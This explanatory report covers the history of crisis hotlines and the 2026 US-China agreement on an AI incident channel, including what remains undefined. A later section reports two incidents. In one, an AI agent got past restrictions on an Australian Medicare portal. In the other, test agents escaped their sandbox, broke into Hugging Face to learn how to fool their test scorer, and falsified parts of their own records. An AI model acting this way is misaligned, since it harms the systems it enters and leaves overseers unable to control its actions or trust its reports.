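# Crisis channels between states for AI incidents, and how they fail

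## What crisis channels between states are and how they began

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement that lets two governments reach each other quickly in a crisis. The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which has operated since 1963. A hotline is a crisis channel for leaders or senior commanders only. Other channels are used for more routine messages, such as telling the other government about a missile test before its radar operators see it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or unauthorised access, whether by accident or by design.

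All these arrangements are meant for cases where a government sees something happen, cannot tell whether it is an accident or an attack, and may have to act before it finds out. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flown by Captain Charles Maultsby strayed into Soviet airspace before returning to Alaska. The next day, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy, asking whether such a plane could not easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber and push Moscow to "a fateful step" (quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2010). A notification, meaning a message that tells another state about an event it might otherwise discover and misread, might have removed the doubt, but the two governments had no fast way to send one.

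### The letters of October 1962

Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October 1962 took about eleven and a half hours to get from the US embassy in Moscow to the White House. The long, conciliatory letter suggested that if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, the Soviet military specialists there would no longer be needed. A messenger brought it to the embassy at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff translated it, and their cable, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is marked 7 p.m. in Moscow, or noon in Washington. According to a note in the State Department's edition of the letter, reprinted as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the text passed to the White House at 9:15 p.m., more than nine hours after the time on the cable. Diplomatic messages then went over ordinary commercial circuits. A *New York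 Times* report of the period, quoted by Dead Presidents Daily (2007), attributed the delay to transmission, coding and decoding, translation and delivery.

Kennedy's answer went out by cable at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, according to the heading of *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962). More than 34 hours had passed since the messenger reached the embassy, some of them spent in deliberation. By then a second Soviet letter had arrived, demanding that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. The Soviet leadership feared an invasion of Cuba and had this letter read out on Soviet radio rather than wait for translators and telegraph clerks, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy's advisers now had two letters that contradicted each other. The security scholar Steven Miller writes in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) that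 the advisers based decisions on speculation about what Moscow intended.

Radio was quick, and both leaders came to rely on it. On 28 October Kennedy replied to another Khrushchev broadcast before the official text had reached him, as he explained at the start of *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). But allies, rivals and the public at home also hear a broadcast, which makes it harder for a leader to drop a demand made in one. Private communication was makeshift. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, the president's brother Robert gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. At the same meeting, they also discussed a secret bargain over the missiles in Turkey.

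### How the 1963 line worked

The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, traces it through the disarmament proposals of the early 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union both included better communication between heads of government in their 1962 drafts for general disarmament, but the Soviet side would not separate it from the rest of its programme. After the crisis, the United States proposed it as a separate measure. Its working paper of 12 December 1962, submitted to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, warned that one side could mistake the other's accidents or unauthorised acts for deliberate ones, and that "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response" (quoted in Miller). The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in April 1963, the two governments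 signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

The hardware was a set of teleprinters, machines that type out text sent over a wire. The red telephone shown in films and election advertisements never existed (Smithsonian Magazine, *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*). The designers chose text because speech is easy to misinterpret, especially through an interpreter and under strain. A typed message also gives advisers the exact wording to study before the leader answers.

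Each side wrote in its own language. Under the annex to the memorandum, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow gave Washington four sets of Russian-alphabet equipment and received four English-alphabet sets. According to an American press caption from August 1963, preserved by Crypto Museum, using both languages protected against translation errors. The receiving government's own translators worked from the original words and could check them again if a phrase looked odd. In October 1962 the embassy had translated messages before cabling them, but now messages could be sent without waiting for translation.

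The link had to be encrypted because its main circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), and an eavesdropper could have tapped it in any of those places. Both terminals had coding machines that ran on key tapes. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and gave them to the other government's embassy in its own capital for delivery. Neither had to show the other how it protected the rest of its traffic.

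A second circuit went by radio through Tangier, and the annex required equipment at both ends that could switch to it promptly if the cable failed. Radio had its own weaknesses. TIME's *Untangling the Hot Line* reported that static and bad weather had at times put the hotline out of service, luckily when neither side had anything urgent to send.

An emergency line may sit idle for months, and a fault can go unnoticed in that time, so American and Soviet operators tested theirs constantly. The blog post *red telephone* (2020), on Perfect for Roquefort Cheese, describes hourly tests in which the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain and the Soviets sent Chekhov. Literature makes good test material because it uses the whole alphabet, gives the people who read it practice, and won't be mistaken for a political signal.

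The memorandum required each government to deliver any message promptly to its head of government but let each decide how. It set no deadline for the leader to read or answer a message. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, with a relay to the White House, according to the press captions in WBEZ's *World History Moment*.

Later upgrades mainly improved reliability and speed. Negotiators worried that the link might fail in an emergency, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, with several terminals in each country. These came into service only in January 1978. FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union required the old circuits to keep running until the responsible agencies on both sides agreed they were no longer needed. The radio circuit then closed and the cable stayed as a backup.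 In 1984 the two sides agreed to add facsimile machines, which were working by 1986. These were faster than teleprinters and could send maps and charts, which help show where a ship or missile is. A dedicated computer network for email followed in 2008.

Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who judged in 1991 that the line still could not keep Moscow and Washington connected through a strategic nuclear exchange.

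### Leaders, duty officers and commanders

A head of state is the wrong recipient for most messages. The American drafters of 1962 wanted to reserve the link between heads of state for military crises that directly threatened one of the two countries and moved too fast for normal consultation. Governments have since built other channels for lower-level officials, which differ in who speaks, how often and about what.

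| Channel | Who speaks | How often | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline (Washington–Moscow, 1963) | Heads of state or government | Rarely | Crises that could lead to war |
| Notification centre (Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987) | Duty officers and experts | Routinely, around the clock | Events and data that agreements require each side to report |
| Military operational line (US–Russian line for Syria) | Officers whose forces operate close together | As often as operations demand | Aircraft, ships and troops that might collide or misread each other |

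A notification centre is a permanently staffed office that sends and receives notifications in agreed formats. The American and Soviet centres grew out of an argument that a communications link alone was not enough. In 1985 William Ury, a negotiation specialist, proposed that the two countries create a joint crisis-control centre. In 1987 they set up something more modest, an office in each capital, staffed around the clock. Over time the centres came to handle all the notifications that the two countries' arms control agreements required. The routine is useful whatever the messages contain, because officers who exchange forms every week know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like, so they can notice an abnormal one.

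Military lines help keep a mishap from escalating. Under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two navies could resolve a dangerous manoeuvre between themselves before it became a dispute between governments. Miller notes that the line for Syria appears to have been in regular use while American and Russian forces operated there. The leaders' hotline is designed to bypass most of the government, which lets leaders communicate faster but without the advice and intelligence that the ordinary process would have supplied. Miller treats the lower channels as supplements to the hotline, since the two leaders must still deal with any emergency those channels fail to contain.

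### What each side had to report

A working line does not settle which events call for a message. In 1962 the United States had thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which the leaders might use theirs. For nuclear accidents the two governments later decided otherwise. On 30 September 1971, the day they signed the satellite agreement, they also signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually known as the accidents agreement. It set out three duties to notify:

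- Each side had to tell the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon it was also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.
- Each side had to report at once if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with those systems or their communications, again where this could create a risk of nuclear war.
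- Each side had to announce in advance any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.

In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each government agreed to act in ways the other would be less likely to misinterpret, and either could ask for information. Urgent messages were to go mainly over the hotline. Routine advance notices of launches moved to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers after 1987.

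The first two duties depended on a threshold, the level of seriousness above which a state had to notify. The agreed threshold was a risk of nuclear war, and each government judged for itself whether an incident had reached it. A cautious official could therefore stay silent without clearly breaking the agreement. But the duty to notify also covered events that the reporting state did not itself understand, because the agreement used the word "unexplained".

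### From detection to decision

To explain Maultsby's flight while he was still in Soviet airspace, Washington would have had to get a message through before anybody fired. Somebody in the US Air Force would first have had to notice that he was off course and tell an official who could speak for the government. That official would have had to decide to tell Moscow, and so admit an intrusion at a very dangerous moment. The message would then have had to reach someone with the authority to restrain the Soviet air defences. That person would have had to believe it, even though a government that had sent the pilot on a hostile mission would also have said he was lost. A message as slow as the previous day's letter would have arrived about half a day late.

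A warning works only if someone detects the incident, reports it, decides to notify the other state, and sends the message, and if the message then reaches someone with authority, is believed, and arrives in time. If each of these seven steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole process would succeed slightly less than half the time. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a better cable has limited effect. The 1963 line made sending much faster and gave messages a fixed route to the leader's staff. The accidents agreement addressed the decision to notify, but neither measure could make a suspicious recipient believe a message.

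An AI incident makes the early steps harder. Nuclear weapons and missile warning systems belong to the state, and its officers are usually the first to know when something goes wrong with them. AI systems usually belong to private companies. The engineers at the company running the system, or the company whose computers it has entered, will often know about an incident hours or days before any ministry does. The government can't report anything until one of these companies tells it, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to confirm the facts first.

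The sender may also not know why its own system acted, particularly if the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks through many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A developer can have a full record of an agent's commands and still be unable to tell whether the agent misread its instructions, an outsider steered it, or it was pursuing an aim that nobody had given it. Attribution, the judgement of who caused an event and whether they intended it, is normally the receiving state's problem, but here the sending state shares it. The 1971 agreement offers a precedent for reporting such an event before anyone has explained it, but a government that had ordered the intrusion could also claim not to know why its system acted.

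## What the United States and China have agreed on AI incidents

The United States and China have each published one sentence about their channel for AI incidents. The US sentence was released on 25 September 2026, and China released a nearly identical one the next day. Both commit the two governments to establishing the channel, without further detail. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since described what he expects from it. He has also announced a separate understanding about military uses of AI, which appears in no written statement. All this resulted from more than two years of intermittent talks.

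### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which approached the talks as a specialised way to manage risk. Beijing, by contrast, seemed to treat them much like earlier climate dialogues, as a technical discussion that would also help steady the wider relationship. Chinese agencies for science, industry, economic planning and internet regulation played a supporting role. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

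In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny having made the commitment. It covered only the decision itself, not the warning systems or intelligence analysis on which a leader would base it, and neither side offered a way to check compliance.

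President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July, officials were planning talks for September, before Xi's return visit, which would be the first talks on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cited Reuters.

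The talks, led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, took place in New York on 20 September, during what China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called consultations on economic and trade issues. The two teams discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. In the preparatory meetings, Bessent focused on setting up the channel, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

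The American lead had therefore passed from security officials to the Treasury. Bessent and He can bargain on behalf of their leaders and reach them quickly, but neither runs an office that deals with computer intrusions in the middle of the night. The choice also ties AI to trade. Preparations for the next round went through the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to a Taiwanese report, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. That gives the AI talks a calendar and senior attention. It also means that the people responsible for the AI talks would be on opposite sides of any new tariff dispute, and the current trade truce is short. The two governments had extended it by only two months beyond 10 November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

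### The texts of 25 and 26 September

The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is a list of eight points, the seventh of which covers AI. The State Council published the list, and the state news agency Xinhua carried it as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the two AI clauses, using the American wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

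| Clause | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
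| Channel | Both "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Both "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The English versions are so close that the two governments probably worked from a common draft. An exchange in October would have met the American date but missed the Chinese one, though this difference has had no practical effect. Neither government specified who had to meet for the exchange to count.

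The sentence on the channel is the same in both texts except for the name of the technology. It is a promise to create the channel, with no deadline. The White House described the dialogue as already existing but the channel as still to be created.

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list does not include that point. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported, and kept using its own. A Chinese official can therefore accept an American message about an "SI incident" without agreeing to the name.

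For now, both names cover the same technology in the United States. Within days of the summit, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new term. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that US law already gives to "artificial intelligence". But the order asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, which could be wider or narrower. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines that surpass humans in every field. If US law moved towards that meaning, Washington could argue that an intrusion by an ordinary AI agent was not an SI incident, while Beijing's text would still cover it.

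The Chinese list ends with a separate commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Neither government has explained how this memorandum would relate to the AI incident channel.

### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents.

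According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted each government to have a way of giving the other "prompt" warning when one of its own models is involved in a "serious" incident. This is narrower than the September text, which refers only to incidents. "Serious" suggests a threshold, "prompt" a standard of speed, and the reference to a government's own models a rule about which side should send the warning. But this is one negotiator's description in a speech, so it does not bind Beijing.

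Reports differ on the date of the next exchange. The Korea Times took the September wording to refer to the leaders' own meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, which they held on 19 November. If so, the two governments kept their promise. But udn reported that they had confirmed a separate round of AI talks for 27 November, to follow the one in September. The available coverage ends around 24 November, so it does not show whether that round took place.

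### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting has one sentence on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. A longer Korean-language version, Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), adds that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "SI". The two names coexist, with "AI" in Xi's remarks and "SI" in Trump's. Neither version mentions military action or the AI incident channel.

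Bessent gave a different account the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US-funded broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

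Trump described the outcome in looser terms. At a press conference on 20 November he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from 19 November that, according to Trump, both leaders wanted regulations.

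China's silence does not show that Bessent invented the agreement. Beijing may have chosen to leave a military commitment out of its published summary of the meeting. Xi may also have made a general remark about human control that the American side heard as something firmer. His published words fit either explanation. They cover all AI, both civilian and military, but only as a goal for the two countries to work towards, whereas Bessent described a rule that both had accepted.

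The leaders could agree on written language in Shenzhen when they wanted to. On the day of the meeting, China, Russia and the United States released a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Two years earlier in Lima, Biden and Xi both included a shorter commitment on human control in their readouts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima commitment, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

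### How two accounts could feed a dispute

Bessent's wordings imply different rules. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, a drone that selects its own target breaks the agreement. If the rule covers only major operations, the same drone may be allowed, and the two sides would have to agree on what "major" means. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands.

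Suppose an AI agent run by the Chinese military shuts down an American port's software overnight, without any officer approving that step. Washington could call this a breach of what Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Beijing could answer that it had published no such commitment, or that a human was involved because an officer had approved the operation at the start. Both answers would be consistent with the public record. The dispute would then shift from the incident to whether Xi had broken his word to Trump, which is harder for either leader to drop.

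The United States would be in a weaker position if the agent belonged to the American military, because China could quote the US Treasury secretary, who announced the rule on television. By publicising an understanding that China had left out of its readout, the United States gave China a standard to hold it to without getting a matching public commitment.

The understanding could also discourage honest warnings. After an accident of this kind, the most useful thing a government could say is that its system acted without orders. Under the broad version of Bessent's rule, the government would then be admitting a violation, so its officials would have a reason to wait for the investigation or write something vaguer. The 1971 accidents agreement, by contrast, required each side to report unauthorised nuclear incidents.

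### What remains unpublished

InfoCom noted in September that the White House had announced no start date for the channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In mid-November EconoTimes found that public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. At least six terms are missing from the public record:

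- The definition of an incident. In September Xi spoke of guarding together against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That phrase describes what people do with AI. An agent that breaks into a foreign network on nobody's instructions fits Bessent's "serious incidents" better than it fits Xi's phrase.
- The threshold. Bessent's word is "serious", and udn described the channel as one for major AI emergencies. Neither government has attached a type of target or an amount of damage to these words, although outside experts have proposed triggers.
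- The side that must send the warning. Bessent's description points to the government whose model caused the trouble. That leaves out an incident that the victim notices first. It is also unclear who would report on a model that anyone can download, if an unknown group in another country was running it.
- The office at each end. A finance ministry, a cyber agency and a military command keep different hours and have different powers. A warning that arrives at the wrong one has to find its way through another country's bureaucracy.
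- The duty to reply. Without an agreed time for at least acknowledging a message, the sender cannot tell whether the other side is studying it, has lost it or is refusing to answer.
- The protection of shared information. A warning detailed enough to act on might identify an unpatched software flaw or explain how a model got round its safeguards. The recipient could use either for an attack of its own, so a cautious sender would remove the details that the recipient most needs.

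The two governments may have settled some of these points privately. They would have good reason to keep contact details and message formats secret. But if a threshold is secret, the companies that run AI systems cannot know which events to report, a problem that did not arise with nuclear weapons.

### A useful start or a symbol

Bessent argues that the two competitors need the channel to avoid misunderstanding each other's systems while they race, and that the dialogue does not hinder American efforts to stay ahead. Some Chinese academics are also hopeful. In an analysis published after the May summit, Fudan University (2026) argued that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects for cooperation remained promising. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times in November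 that joint work against fentanyl shows what practical cooperation can achieve where interests coincide. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting the relationship as improving, but the fentanyl example suggests that agencies can work together while their governments compete.

Sceptics point to how little either government has committed to do. The NPR report carried by KJZZ concluded that Trump's November trip had produced agreements to continue discussions more than concrete changes. After the Beijing summit, Stanford University's DigiChina project referred to the "uncertain promise" of newly announced channels in its introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a set of specialist commentaries. Officials who regard warnings about AI as a rival's trick may also treat a message on the channel as one. Before the September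 summit, Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media had accused an American AI executive of fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

The history of the US-Soviet hotline gives some support to starting with a limited agreement, since the duty to report nuclear accidents came eight years after the 1963 memorandum. But that memorandum specified how the line would work. Washington and Beijing have published neither a technical plan for the AI incident channel nor a list of events to report.

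No other pair of states is publicly known to have a channel for AI incidents, so the negotiators have no working model to copy. The nearest precedent between rivals is a 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to exchange notifications about cyber incidents through their existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The United States and China have announced no equivalent for AI, so the public record supports the sceptics' view of what exists today. A named office in each capital and a successful test message would be the first evidence against that view. The two governments could do both without agreeing on what an AI incident is.

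## How an AI incident reaches a government and becomes a notification

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long detection and reporting, the first steps of a warning, can take. Both involved AI agents that the American company OpenAI was running internally with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In June an agent entered an Australian government website, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian authorities noticed for weeks. In July hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed within days but could not tell whose agents they were. Neither incident caused grave damage or a dispute between the United States and China, so the conditions for detection and reporting were fairly easy.

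### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it got past restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

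Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face attack, when it began to review old records of what its agents had done. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order.

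| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The email came 83 days after the event, and the prime minister's office learned of the event after 92 days. OpenAI had written to a Services Australia address for public reports of security flaws. The message arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. They rated the impact as low, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The directorate arranged a call with OpenAI's security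 team in San Francisco for the following week. The national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until Saturday, and a minister's aide had to ask whether anyone had told the institute.

Officials would probably have handled a more serious incident faster, because this one's low rating gave them little reason to hurry. Greater severity would not necessarily have shortened the first 54 days, when nobody knew anything had happened. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese complained mainly about OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

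### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and each other. On 11 July they entered the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, and on 13 July Hugging Face cut off their access, according to a summary of the company's timeline by the blogger Philipp Dubach.

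Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion on 16 July. By then it knew that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, and it had reported it to the police. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the agents ran on. The attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, or downloaded a model that had none.

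Its investigators also needed AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government agency trying to identify its attacker could lose hours in the same way.

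After breaking into Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, where a monitoring system flagged unusual use of credentials on 19 July. Staff investigating the alert uncovered the agents' activity and connected it to the breach at Hugging Face on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had. The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that the two companies' first accounts described materially different routes into the system.

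OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same message board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and testing resumed after the security team repaired it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that outage did not know of the message board or understand its significance. Part of the company therefore had the information roughly six weeks before the attack, but the people who could have acted on it did not have it.

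Outside researchers then tried to establish why the agents had done it. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices, where they worked with about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these had been given impossible tasks. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement that the models were after the test's solutions.

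Both explanations amount to cheating in a test, but getting from the first to the second took five weeks, even with the owner's cooperation. The second explanation also rests on incomplete evidence. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI tools for much of the reading and described those tools as often unreliable, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records examined. OpenAI's own investigation was outside the agreed scope, so the researchers could not say whether the company should have found the cause sooner.

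If the same agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for espionage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, to imagine that a foreign state was behind the intrusion. He answered that "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and that indictments or sanctions would eventually follow. Between 13 and 20 July, Washington could not have offered Beijing a better explanation, because OpenAI did not yet have one. It could honestly have said that it knew of no such operation and was asking its companies. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote in November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that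 no deliberate attack was under way.

### What the law requires companies to report

Several governments have passed laws that require companies to report incidents. They disagree about who should report and what should count.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
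| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
| The EU's AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
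| China's 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Operators of networks in China that suffer an incident | The provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | An incident above a set grade, for example a leak of more than a million people's personal data | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

California's law was in force in July, but the attack on Hugging Face fell outside it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, after either the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. One requires harm from a "catastrophic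 risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Whether the incident fits that last category is debatable. The law excludes only deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing the ability to hack, though KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. A stricter regulator might have argued that agents that tampered with their own records met the definition, but it would also have had to show that they materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

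California's next two AI laws instead set standards for AI auditors and create a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Six companies have also signed an accord with the White House. On 3 December 2026 the two sides set dates for hiring external auditors and for internal controls meant to stop models entering systems in unexpected ways. The milestones reported by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA include no duty to tell the government if a model still enters a system in this way.

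Harm also triggers reporting under the European act, but the accompanying code of practice is more specific about intrusions. Companies that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. The Californian and New York deadlines also depend on the developer's knowledge. In the Medicare case, a five-day or 72-hour limit could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but none of the 54 days before that record.

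China's measures require the operator of the affected network to report an incident, whereas the American and European laws put that duty on the developer of the AI model. The developer's government, which would have the most to explain, could therefore be the last to find out. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power company's systems, officials in Beijing could know within hours, while Washington might have heard nothing from the developer. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American network, the Chinese measures would not require the developer to tell Beijing unless its own network had also suffered an incident.

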